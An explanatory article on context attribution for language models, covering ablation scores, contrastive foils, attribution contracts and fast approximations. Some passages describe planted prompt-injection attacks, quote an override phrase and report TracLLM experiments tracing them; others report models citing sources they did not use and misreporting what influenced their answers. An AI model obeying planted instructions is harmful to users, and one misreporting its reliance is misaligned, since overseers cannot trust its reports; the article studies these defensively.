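# Context attribution for autoregressive language models: measuring how a prompt influences generated text, and where the measurements mislead

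## What context attribution measures

Context attribution means scoring the parts of a language model's prompt by how much each influenced the text the model generated. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write. It can be a single line, but it often runs to thousands of words because software has added documents to it, such as news articles from a web search, a contract to summarise, or passages that a search engine pulled from a company's files (an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). When a sentence in the answer looks wrong, someone may want to know which part of the prompt it came from.

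*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) named the task and defined it formally. Someone checking a summary can use attribution scores to look for the passage behind a doubtful claim. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a summary containing a fact that is not in the original document. The right fix depends on whether a span of the document or the model's own earlier sentences led to the error. An engineer with a faulty retrieval system has the same problem across many passages. In this setting, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to improve answers from Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, on two question-answering datasets. They asked the model each question again with only the highest-scored sentences in the prompt.

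Context attribution can also help trace attacks in which someone plants an instruction in a web page ("ignore everything else and say that...") for a model to read. In tests with both handwritten and machine-optimised attacks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the planted text received the highest score of any source more than 95% of the time. An instruction that the model ignores has no influence to measure, so the technique is better suited to explaining a hijacked answer than to screening documents in advance.

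### How a model produces a response

A small example will help from here on. All its numbers are fictitious. The prompt holds four sentences:

- s1: "Mara's train leaves at 14:10"
- s2: "The journey takes 2 h 40 min"
- s3: "The station café has blue chairs"
- s4: "The 14:10 departure is confirmed"

The question is when Mara arrives, and the model writes "Mara arrives at 16:50."

An autoregressive language model writes that sentence one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the input, and runs the model again. The choice of "16:50" therefore depends on both the prompt and the tokens the model has already generated, "Mara arrives at", which are called the *generated prefix*. The whole text to be explained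 is the *response*.

Write P for the prompt and r₁, …, r_T for the tokens of the response R. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities at each step, and its logarithm, the log-probability, is therefore a sum:

$$\log p(R \mid P) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(r_t \mid P, r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1})$$

The sum is easier to work with. The probability of a response several hundred tokens long is a vanishingly small number, and the sum also makes it possible to see which tokens account for a change. The table does this for the train example, first with the full prompt and then with s2, the journey time, taken out. (It treats "16:50" as one token. A real model would probably split it.)

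| Token | Probability, full prompt | Log-probability | Probability without s2 | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| arrives | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| at | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 16:50 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| . | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| Whole response | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.007 | −5.01 |

Without the journey time the log-probability of the response falls by 4.50, and the entire fall comes from one token.

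Taking out s2 is an *ablation*, which means removing or replacing one or more parts of the prompt to see how the model's output probabilities change. The right-hand columns also depend on *fixed-response scoring*, in which the model doesn't generate a new answer but only recomputes how probable each of the original five tokens is under the shortened prompt. Nguyen insists that a test of prompt scores for a stretch of text should rescore the original generation, because generating a new one answers a different question.

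Removing s1 shows the difference. Because s4 still gives the departure time, the probability of "16:50" might fall only from 0.90 to 0.80. Fixed-response scoring measures this as a drop of 0.12 in log-probability, but someone who sampled a few new answers would mostly see "16:50" again and conclude that s1 had no influence. Regeneration still has defenders, since a changed answer is what a user would notice. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach. It withholds a piece of information that points to a known answer and samples four new answers. The piece counts as influential if the model gave the known answer with the piece present and at most one of the four new samples gives it without. This definition treats information that only reinforces what the model would have said anyway as non-influential, even though fixed-response scoring can give it a positive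 score.

### Sources in, scores out

The formal definition is short. Divide the context into d parts, called *sources*. A context attribution method is a function

$$\tau : S^d \to \mathbb{R}^d$$

where S is the set of possible sources. The method takes in s₁, …, s_d and returns d real numbers, one for each source, given a particular model, question and response. In the train example d is 4. Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the user's question apart from the context, so the question receives no score. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, define the same task at a finer grain, as a mapping from a model, a chosen part of its output and the prompt to one score per prompt token.

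The analyst chooses how finely to divide the prompt into sources, which can be words, sentences, paragraphs or documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences, which off-the-shelf software can mark. Some prompts have obvious divisions, such as those between retrieved documents or worked examples. Worledge, Shen and colleagues point out in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) that for other prompts, the person who designs the task has to draw the boundaries.

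The response needs a boundary too. A summary may make ten claims of which only one is suspect, and a score for the whole summary would blur them together. The definition therefore extends to a selected statement, meaning any unbroken run of tokens from r_i to r_j. In place of the probability of the whole response, one uses

$$p(r_i, \ldots, r_j \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

where C is the context and Q the question. Everything the model wrote before the statement stays in the input unchanged, and so any influence that reached the statement by way of that earlier text goes uncounted.

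The definition leaves open what the scores mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues write that each score should signify the source's "importance" to the response, but add that importance could mean more than one thing.

### Cause and support

Attributing a statement to a source could mean that the source caused the model to write the statement, or that the source supports it. Worledge and colleagues named these *contributive* and *corroborative* attribution because two research communities were using the word "attribution" for unrelated techniques.

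A source can corroborate a statement by containing it word for word, paraphrasing it, or logically implying it. Corroboration depends only on the two texts, so, as Worledge and colleagues note, the same sources would corroborate the same output if a different model had produced it. Contribution depends on how a particular model produced the output on a particular occasion, and another model might have produced the same sentence in a different way.

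The difference between causing a claim and supporting it is clearest when a model misreads something. Suppose the model had answered "Mara arrives at 14:10", having taken the departure time in s1 for the arrival time. Then s1 (and to a lesser extent s4) caused the claim, but s1 does not support it. A search for supporting sources would find none, while a contributive method should identify the misread sentence, which is what someone correcting the error needs.

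Cohen-Wang and colleagues report a real example of this, although they use it to make a different point. They gave Llama-3-8B the 98-sentence Wikipedia article on the climate of Antarctica and asked about the weather in January. Their method, ContextCite, fits a simple model to the effects of removing many combinations of sentences. It assigned high scores to two sentences, 58.1 and 33.9, and the next score shown is 3.06. One of them gives monthly means at McMurdo Station ranging from −26 °C in August to −3 °C in January. Llama's answer gives −26 °C to −3 °C as the range *in January*. The high score is right, because the sentence influenced the answer, but the resulting claim is false, so anyone who took the score as a mark of good evidence would have been misled.

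In the opposite case, a source supports a statement without having caused it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. If the model learned the answer in training, it can write "Berlin" from memory, then find a retrieved document that agrees and cite it. The citation is correct, and a reader sees the same output as if the model had relied on the document. They call this post-rationalisation, and count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

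Wallat and colleagues tested this by taking short phrases that Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for cited answers, had attributed to a document. They pasted each phrase into a different document and ran the question again. The model cited the altered document for the phrase in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was one the model had judged relevant but had not cited before. This suggests that the model often cites by matching words. But the 57% applies only to altered documents, so it doesn't show how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. The test also assumes that pasting in a phrase doesn't change how the model reaches its answer. The researchers acknowledge this assumption and call their evidence limited.

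An example in *ProvenAI* (2026) shows how widely the two kinds of attribution can differ. A model had to say whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood were of the same nationality, with ten retrieved documents in the prompt. It answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents that the dataset lists as evidence. However, when the documents were removed one at a time, removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the set of citations. This is only one example, and the criterion is loose because a changed citation counts even if the answer stays the same. Still, it suggests that a perfect citation score doesn't establish which documents influenced the output.

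Tracing a response to *training data* is a separate task, but the terms are easy to confuse because Worledge and colleagues originally defined contributive attribution only for training documents. Their definition compares the model with one trained without the document in question. Retraining a large model for each document would take too much compute, so practical methods approximate the comparison. Only in an appendix do they consider material in the prompt, asking what the output would be if the source had not been in the context. We can test this directly by deleting the source and running the model again.

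In the Berlin case, tracing through training data and context attribution should give different results. Tracing would look for the documents from which the model learned the fact, while context attribution, if it works as Cohen-Wang and colleagues intend, would credit no part of the prompt. Mara's journey is made up partly so that no training document can contain her arrival time. The model's ability to add 2 h 40 min to 14:10 did come from training, but no score on s1 to s4 reflects it.

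### Influence on what, compared with what, confirmed how

A statement such as "s2 has a score of 4.50" is therefore incomplete. Anyone who produces or reads a score has to establish what is being influenced, what the comparison is with, and how to confirm the influence.

The target might be the single token "16:50", the sentence, or a whole page of output, and the score might describe a probability or a change in the final answer. In the table, scoring the time gives the same result as scoring the full sentence because the probabilities of the other four tokens do not change. In a long response, the probabilities of other tokens would change too, so the choice of target would matter.

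Influence is also always relative to some alternative prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete a source's tokens, and note that one could replace them with a placeholder instead. *Cited but Unused* (2026) replaces a value in the passages with a false one wherever it occurs, including in titles, and then generates a new answer. If the model reports the false value, it took it from the passages. If it keeps the original value, it relied on memory. Changing the journey time in s2 to 3 h 40 min should make a model that uses s2 answer 17:50, while deleting s2 may make the same model say that it cannot tell. Both experiments show dependence on s2, but there is no reason to expect the same number from each because they compare the original prompt with different alternatives.

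Contributive scores are, at least in principle, easier to confirm than citations. If a source led to the response, removing it should make the response much less probable, and anyone with access to the model's probabilities can check this. Reading the top-scored sentences to see whether they make sense tests only whether they appear to support the response.

Asking the model what it relied on cannot replace measurement either. Zhou and colleagues gave eleven frontier models factual questions with a user's suggested answer attached, and had them end each reply by naming any supplied information the answer depended on. They compared these statements with the effect of withholding the suggestion. Balanced accuracy, the average of the models' accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, was between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. Nine of the models acknowledged only 1 to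 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Four open-weight models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 to 0.90 after fine-tuning on corrected statements, but making those corrections still required measuring influence by withholding the information and sampling new answers.

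## Fixing the question before computing a score

*The Attribution Contract* (Nguyen, 2026) proposes stating five choices with every score, and uses a translation to show why. Given the prompt "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'", a model generates "Le chien est noir." The French words just before "noir", "Le chien est", help a great deal in predicting it, but someone asking where its meaning came from should get the answer "black". Both are correct answers to different questions, and the same attribution method can return either one, depending on how the analyst sets it up.

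### The five parts of the question

Nguyen calls the full specification an *attribution contract* and writes it as

$$\mathcal{A} = (S, C, O, P, E)$$

- S is the model score, the quantity that the method traces back to the input. It might be a token's probability, its log-probability or its *logit*, the raw number a model computes for each token in its vocabulary before converting them all into probabilities.
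- C is whatever stays fixed. A fixed token remains in the input with its real value, but the method never varies it, so it cannot receive a score.
- O is the output to be explained, such as one token, a phrase or the whole response.
- P is the process by which the model generates text.
- E is the set of features eligible for credit.

For an autoregressive model, P is always left-to-right generation. Nguyen includes it because of diffusion language models, which start from masked or noisy text and refine it over many steps. When completing "The capital of France is", a diffusion model might first choose "city" and later change it to "Paris". An analyst could then ask which step made the change, a question that doesn't apply to autoregressive models.

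C can cover more than text, such as the routing in models that send each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks. Nguyen also compared fixing that routing with letting the model recompute it.

The choice of E is easy to overlook because software often makes it by default. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) makes the set of sources an explicit input to the attribution function, alongside the model, the input text and the generated text. The same function can then score either the parts of a supplied context or the model's own intermediate reasoning. The paper calls the second use thought attribution.

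For autoregressive models Nguyen sets out three combinations, shown here for the French sentence.

| Setting | Output explained | Score | What stays fixed | Eligible for credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | "noir" | Log-probability of "noir" | Nothing | Prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Prompt-conditioned | "noir" | Log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | Prompt only |
| Span-level | "Le chien est noir" | Log-probability of the whole sentence | The French sentence | Prompt only |

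In Nguyen's illustration, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est" in the local setting and to "black" in the prompt-conditioned setting, even though the score and the output are the same in both.

The span-level setting adds up the log-probabilities of all the French tokens, so it can attribute "chien" to "dog" and "noir" to "black". The French sentence stays fixed, so if we delete "dog", the model still conditions on "Le chien est" when it scores "noir". The sum includes the effect of "dog" on "chien", but it doesn't measure how the rest of the sentence would have changed if the model had generated another noun. Nguyen's description of the prompt's influence in this setting as propagating through the chain of generated tokens needs that qualification.

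### The self-attribution fallacy

Choosing the wrong setting can misdirect debugging. Nguyen's example is the faulty summary mentioned earlier, in which a practitioner finds a name that the source document doesn't contain. The practitioner runs integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each token along a path from a blank input to the real one. The input is the document followed by the summary up to the name. The method gives most of the credit to the summary words just before the name and little to the document. This result can easily mislead the practitioner into concluding that the document had nothing to do with the error and that the model's own earlier text caused it.

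The scores may be accurate, but they come from the local next-token setting. They show which tokens helped predict the name at that position, and the preceding words of a sentence nearly always help. The practitioner wanted to know which parts of the document explain the invented name. Nguyen uses the term *self-attribution fallacy* for treating credit assigned to the generated prefix as an answer to a question about the prompt.

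Nguyen's remedy treats the name as a selected statement, with the summary fixed up to that point and only the document eligible. This matches the practitioner's question much better, but it measures only *direct influence*, the effect of a source on a token when the generated prefix stays fixed. It misses influence that passes through earlier sentences. Suppose a garbled line in the document led the model to write a false sentence early in the summary, and that sentence made the invented name almost certain. With the false sentence still in place, deleting the garbled line would barely change the probability of the name, so the document would again get a low score even though the error began there.

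### How far the scores move

Nguyen measured the effect of these choices by applying integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, an open-weight model, with 120 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. When the prompt and the prefix were both eligible, and positive and negative scores were counted alike, the generated prefix accounted for 29% of the total, the question for 25%, and the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the question) for 10%. The remaining 36% went to template tokens, which mark where each part of the conversation begins and ends. Much of that share went to the first token in the sequence, which tends to attract a model's attention although it has no content.

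Excluding the template tokens, the prefix receives 45% of the attribution, so someone who took this map to show only the prompt's influence would misread nearly half of it.

Discarding the prefix's scores afterwards and keeping those of the prompt tokens doesn't fix the problem. When Nguyen held the prefix fixed and recomputed the scores, the new ranking of the prompt tokens had a rank correlation of only 0.63 with the old one, where 1 would mean an identical order. The overlap between the two top-five lists was 0.56, or a little under three tokens out of five. The likely reason is that integrated gradients, in the local setting, blanks out the prefix together with the prompt. With the prefix fixed, the method measures the model's sensitivity to the same prompt tokens on a different set of inputs, all of which contain the full prefix.

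The choice of score mattered about as much. Nguyen attributed the same generated token three times and changed only the score, using the token's logit, log-probability and probability.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

This is surprising at first, since a token with a higher log-probability always has a higher probability too. The explanation is in the gradients, which measure how fast a score changes as the input changes. Write z_y for the logit of the generated token y and p_y for its probability. Then

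$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla z_y - \sum_{v} p_v \nabla z_v, \qquad \nabla p_y = p_y \, \nabla \log p_y$$

where v runs over the vocabulary. A prompt token that raises the logits of all candidates equally gets credit when the score is the logit. It gets none when the score is the log-probability, because the subtraction cancels it.

The gap between log-probability and probability has a different cause. At any single input, the second equation multiplies every token's gradient by the same number, p_y, which can't change their order. But integrated gradients adds up gradients from many inputs along its path, and p_y differs between them, so inputs with a higher p_y count for more when the score is the probability. If we instead delete one source at a time and look at a single target, probability and log-probability must give the same ranking, because the logarithm preserves order. We therefore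 shouldn't assume that the correlation of 0.47 holds for methods that work by deletion.

These figures also call for caution because they come from one method and, for the comparisons above, one model. Answers ran to at most 16 tokens, so the prefix's 29% share applies to short factual answers, not to essays or long chains of reasoning. Still, the experiment shows that settings which software documentation may mention only in passing can change which prompt tokens rank highest. When Nguyen tested the local setting's rankings by deleting tokens, they beat random orderings on most targets, so the differences aren't just noise from a poor method.

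The result also affects how we compare methods, because two tools that disagree about a response may both be correct. Nguyen points out that people often treat existing tools as competitors when the tools have different defaults. ContextCite scores parts of the context against the probability of the generated text. Inseq and Captum, two software toolkits, typically explain one next token and let any part of the prefix receive credit. The attribution graphs of Walker and Ewetz assign credit to earlier generated text as well as to the prompt.

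### Why this token and not that one

Even with all five parts settled, a score for one token mixes several reasons for predicting it. A model that writes "barking" has chosen a verb, an "-ing" form, something dogs do and something people might want to stop. Yin and Neubig (2022) separated these reasons in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* by asking why the model predicted one token *instead of* another. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "Can you stop the dog from". An ordinary gradient method tends to give the most credit to the last word, "from", which calls for an "-ing" form. When they asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the credit moved to "dog", and when they compared "barking" with "walking", it moved to "stop".

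The calculation needs only a subtraction. Let q be the model's output for a token, such as its logit, let y_t be the token it produced and y_f the alternative, which Yin and Neubig call the *foil*. Erasing input token x_i gives the contrastive score

$$S^*(x_i) = \big[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

The first bracket is the ordinary erasure score, and the second is the same score for the foil. A positive result means that x_i favours the produced token over the foil. A gradient version takes the gradient of the difference between the two outputs.

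In the train example, a natural foil for "16:50" is the departure time, "14:10". The probabilities below are again invented, and q is the log-probability.

| Prompt | Probability of 16:50 | Probability of 14:10 | Score for 16:50 alone | Score for 16:50 instead of 14:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.90 | 0.05 | – | – |
| Without s1 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.12 | −0.80 |
| Without s2 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 4.50 | 6.98 |

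The departure sentence s1 has a small positive score for "16:50" alone. Against "14:10" its score is negative, because the sentence contains that time and makes the mistaken answer more likely. The two scores for s1 have opposite signs and there is no contradiction between them. (Contrast also removes one of the ambiguities that Nguyen measured. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, so it no longer matters which of them the analyst uses.)

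Yin and Neubig tested their approach on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". Here "teenagers" is the deciding word, because it makes "themselves" the grammatical choice. Across twelve such patterns, in GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally matched the deciding word better than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. The advantage of contrastive scores tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. The test assumes that the model relied on the word a grammarian would pick, which is plausible for simple agreement but not certain.

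Ten graduate students in machine learning also guessed which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. They were right 61.4% of the time without any explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient scores and 65.6% with contrastive ones. With erasure scores, they were right 63.1% of the time with the ordinary version and 64.6% with the contrastive one. Their opinion of the explanations improved much more than their accuracy, as they rated 46.5% of the ordinary erasure explanations useful and 64.9% of the contrastive ones. An explanation that people like better may help them only slightly, and the better argument for contrastive explanations is that they address a narrower question.

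In practice, a suitable foil can be hard to find. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to errors that small Qwen3 models made on four standard benchmarks. They located the first wrong token in each response and looked for a replacement that would have put the model back on a correct course. They also required the model to prefer the wrong token by a clear margin. Only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, yielded a usable pair. On three benchmarks, most of the exclusions were for lack of a valid foil. On the fourth, a set of coding problems, the wrong token itself was harder to locate. An error that builds up over several steps may not start at any single token.

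When a pair exists, the result can be specific. In one case, the prompt forbade commas but Qwen3-0.6B wrote one, and Tan and colleagues compared the comma with the foil "and". The word "commas" in the instruction counted clearly against writing a comma in the larger Qwen3-4B, but not in the 0.6B model. They also tried three other foils for each of 12 sampled failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same. This suggests that a reasonable substitute foil will often do, but 12 cases are few, and the "barking" example shows how much a foil chosen for a different purpose can change the result.

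### Words, sentences or documents

The analyst also has to choose the size of the eligible features. A paragraph's score generally doesn't equal the sum of its sentences' scores. Deleting s1 alone lowered the log-probability of "16:50" by only 0.12 because s4 repeats the departure time, and deleting s4 alone might have about the same effect. Suppose instead that the two sentences form one source. Deleting it removes the departure time from the prompt altogether, and if the probability of "16:50" falls to 0.02, the score is 3.81. An analyst would therefore call the departure time unimportant after scoring the sentences separately, but essential after scoring them as a pair.

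Methods that score tokens first must also choose how to combine the scores. To compare attention weights with ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues added up the weights of all the tokens in each source, so longer sources have more weights to add. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026), which traces claims through conversations, gives each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence, so a single sentence can put a long turn at the top. Neither the sum nor the maximum is the score we would get by deleting the whole source or turn.

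Smaller sources can make an attribution more precise. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B how many field goals in a match report were between 20 and 30 yards, the highest-scored word in one attribution was the "26" of a 26-yard kick, which a sentence score could not have singled out. But word scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of words less accurately than sentence scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of sentences. The researchers suggest this may be because a statement can depend on many separate words, and because words depend on one another more than sentences do. For example, removing "40" from s2 leaves a journey time of "2 h min", and the effect of that on the model is hard to assign to any one word.

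The best unit size also depends on the method. Tang and colleagues compared words with sentences on 20 conversations, using Llama-3.1-8B, and checked the results against links between turns that other language models had annotated. Sentences worked better for averaged attention, probably because single function words and punctuation marks can receive large attention weights, which averaging over a longer span evens out. Words worked better for AttnTrace, which scores repeated random samples of the context, but made it much slower. The reference links record where information came from, so the comparison shows which unit size recovers a plausible history, not necessarily which measures influence best.

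Citations that models write themselves raise the same issue. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) found that changing the size of the citable unit changed measured attribution quality, while answer correctness stayed stable. Larger models lost the most attribution quality when single sentences replaced wider passages. In one part of the test, five of the six pairwise comparisons between models changed with unit size. These results concern citations, not influence, but they show that a benchmark with one fixed unit can favour some models over others.

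A sensible unit is one the reader could act on. Someone repairing a search system can remove a document from the index, so documents are the obvious sources. If the model misread a figure in a contract, the clause or even the number would be more useful. The analyst should choose the unit before seeing the scores, because otherwise it is too easy to keep trying sizes until an expected passage ranks first.

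### The statement to publish with a score

Nguyen's five parts cover most of what a reader needs. They have no separate entry for what takes the place of a source when the method removes it, or for the size of the sources, and both can change the number. A contrastive score also needs its foil. Nguyen doesn't claim that any one contract suits every application, so the purpose of the analysis has to decide between them. For s2 in the train example, a complete statement would read:

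Model M generates text from left to right. Deleting the sentence "The journey takes 2 h 40 min" from its prompt, without replacing it, lowers the log-probability (natural logarithm) of the whole response "Mara arrives at 16:50." by 4.50. The question, the other three sentences and the response tokens stay the same. Only the four sentences in the prompt count as sources, so the question and the model's own earlier tokens cannot receive a score.

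## Removing one source at a time

The score of 4.50 for s2 is a *leave-one-out score*, the fall in the response's log-probability when we remove a single source and change nothing else. With C for the context, Q for the question and R for the response, the score of source s_i is

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

We delete each source in turn, as we did with s2 earlier, and rescore the original response. We subtract the result from the response's log-probability under the full prompt, then put the source back before deleting the next one. In the train example, the four scores might be 0.12 for s1, 4.50 for s2, 0.00 for s3 and 0.12 for s4. A negative score means that the source made the response less likely.

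We can compute these scores without a fitted model or a theory of how the network works inside, so they are a natural target for approximations that take less compute. But a source can score low even when its information was important, as the departure time repeated in s1 and s4 showed.

### What exact scores cost

A prompt of 100 sentences takes 101 passes through the model, one for the full prompt and one for each deletion. A prompt of 10,000 sentences, about the length of two novels, takes 10,001. Each pass is much faster than generating an answer, because the response already exists and the model can compute the probabilities of all its tokens at once, whereas generation needs a new pass for every token.

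A longer prompt requires more passes, and each pass is also longer. Deleting each sentence in turn from a 100-sentence prompt requires the model to process 100 × 99 = 9,900 sentences, compared with about 100 million for a 10,000-sentence prompt. A prompt 100 times as long therefore requires roughly 10,000 times as much processing.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways of reducing this computation. The safest is to reuse the keys and values, which are vectors that a transformer (the kind of network behind nearly all current language models) stores for every token at each layer. These vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if we delete the 60th sentence, the vectors for the first 59 are still correct and only the later text needs processing again. This saves about half the work, averaged over all deletions. In practice, Liu and colleagues measured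 a speedup of about 1.6 times, and the scores matched the exact ones apart from tiny rounding differences.

Working from large blocks to small ones saves more computation. Given ten paragraphs, we can score each by deleting it, join the two with the highest scores into a short prompt, and then delete their sentences one at a time. If a prompt has 10,000 sentences in blocks of 100 and we keep five blocks, we need 100 passes over nearly the full prompt and about 500 over a short one. By Liu and colleagues' formula, this takes about 81 times less computation than exact scoring.

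This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the two correlated at 0.97 for Llama 3.1 70B. But repeated information breaks the assumption. If s1 and s4 were in different paragraphs, deleting either paragraph would barely change the probability of "16:50", and the procedure might discard both. Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates before scoring. Rescoring the response on the shortened prompt would also be sensible, because a large fall in its log-probability would show that the discarded text mattered.

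Using a smaller *proxy model* reduces the computation further. The large model writes the response, and a small one from the same family does all the rescoring. The proxy doesn't need to be able to write the response itself, as long as its probabilities rise and fall with the same deletions. On HotpotQA, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and the scores from a 1-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.88. Proxies from another model family, such as Mistral 7B for Llama 70B, did somewhat worse.

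A proxy can also narrow down the sources before the large model scores them. Liu and colleagues kept the ten sources that the 8B model ranked highest, and these included 85% of the sources to which the 70B model gave exceptionally large scores. The selection missed the other 15%, so the large model would not score them.

Together these techniques ran more than 300 times faster than exact scoring, and about 30 times faster than generating the response. At this speed, Liu and colleagues report only a 10% drop in mean average precision, which here measures how near the top of the ranking the sentences marked by human annotators in HotpotQA come. Agreement with the large model's own exact scores fell further, but they show this only in plots and give no figure for the fastest setting. The plots are more useful for finding out what influenced the model. They show that the combined techniques generally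 gave the best accuracy for a given amount of computing time, although simple attention weights did unexpectedly well with Qwen 2.5 72B.

The test prompts were also fairly short, averaging 38 to 50 sources. Liu and colleagues shortened or excluded longer documents because exact scores for them would have taken too long to compute. The results support using these techniques on a few dozen passages, but we don't know how accurate the rankings would be over 10,000 sentences.

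### Searching a long prompt by splitting it

Someone investigating an attack usually wants to find the few passages responsible, rather than get thousands of scores. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a search that does this. The search divides the prompt into halves, quarters and so on until there are more than K blocks, where K is the number of passages to report. It then scores each block, keeps the K highest-scoring ones, splits those in half and scores again, until every remaining block is a single passage. With K = 5, a prompt of 10,000 passages needs about 12 rounds with at most ten blocks in each. If each round used leave-one-out scores, the search would take about 130 passes, most of them over a small part of the prompt.

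Leave-one-out scores would often mislead this search, because an attacker can plant the same instruction several times. Wang and colleagues therefore compute three scores. The first is the leave-one-out score, and the second is the probability of the response when the block is the only context. For the third, they add the blocks in random orders and record how much each one raises the probability. They average only the largest 20% of these increases, reasoning that a block may matter only when another is already present. They then double the leave-one-out score and give each passage the highest of its three scores. This is a reasonable way to rank suspect passages, but the final score no longer measures the effect of any one change to the prompt, so it can't be checked with a single deletion.

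In the main tests, Wang and colleagues planted text in two kinds of prompt for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They split long documents into 100-word passages and, at five random places, inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer. They also added five false texts per question to a search database, from which the system retrieved 50 texts for the prompt. Every method had to name five passages. The table shows recall, the share of planted passages found, as a range over three datasets, and the average time per response.

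| Method | Recall, long documents | Recall, retrieved texts | Seconds, MuSiQue (long) | Seconds, NQ (retrieved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.13–0.18 | 0.24–0.34 | 192 | 33 |
| Each passage alone | 0.77–0.83 | 0.76–0.87 | 4 | 2 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.60–0.70 | 0.74–0.83 | 411 | 180 |
| TracLLM | 0.77–0.84 | 0.79–0.89 | 404 | 144 |

Leave-one-out scoring found few of the planted passages, because removing one copy of the instruction leaves four others to produce the same answer. TracLLM did far better but was slower, since its extra scores took more time than the search saved at this length (about 110 passages in MuSiQue). Surprisingly, scoring each passage alone nearly matched TracLLM in about 1% of the time. This works here because any one of the planted texts can usually produce the wrong answer by itself.

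Scoring each passage alone fails when the attack needs two texts together. In one test, one planted sentence gave Bob's favourite phrase as "No idea", and another told the model to answer the question with Bob's favourite phrase. With GPT-4o-mini, scoring passages alone found 14% of the planted texts, while TracLLM found 95%. TracLLM also did better when there was only one planted instruction, with a recall of 0.93 against 0.84.

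TracLLM still missed some planted text. In long documents, it missed some because of the five-passage limit. An instruction that falls across a boundary counts as two planted passages, so there can be more than five to find. Retrieved texts don't have this problem, but TracLLM still missed between 11% and 21% of the planted ones. Some of these misses may not be real errors, because the test counts every planted text as a cause of the answer, even if the model ignored it.

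A follow-up experiment avoids that assumption by checking whether the attack still works after removing the five named passages. With three planted instructions in each long document, the share of successful attacks fell from 77–96% to at most 3%. For retrieved texts, it fell from 39–68% to 7–19%. Most of these remaining successes aren't failures of the search, because the model gave the attacker's answer 5–17% of the time even without an attack. The largest gap was on MS-MARCO, where 16% of attacks still succeeded, compared with a background rate of 9%.

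Wang and colleagues also prove that the search finds every responsible text in two idealised cases, provided that K is large enough and the scores that use random orders are exact. In the first case, the response appears only when *all* the responsible texts are present, and in the second, it appears when *any* of them is present. The train example fits neither case, because the answer requires s2 and either s1 or s4.

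### Estimating all the scores at once

AttriBoT and TracLLM give no general guarantee about the size of their errors. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves such a guarantee for an algorithm that estimates every leave-one-out score together. The number of model evaluations the algorithm uses doesn't depend on the length of the prompt.

They start by making deletion gradual. Each source i gets a weight w_i between 0 (fully present) and 1 (deleted), and φ(w) is the log-probability of the response under those weights. We can then expand φ around the full prompt:

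$$\phi(w) = \phi(0) + \sum_i w_i\, \partial_i \phi(0) + \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, w_i w_j + \cdots$$

Deleting only source i sets w_i to 1 and the other weights to 0, so the sum reduces to φ(0) + ∂_iφ(0) + T_ii plus higher-order terms that involve only source i. One backward pass, the calculation used in training to obtain gradients, gives ∂_iφ(0) for all sources at once. The diagonal entries T_ii are harder to compute, because with 10,000 sources the full table T has 100 million entries.

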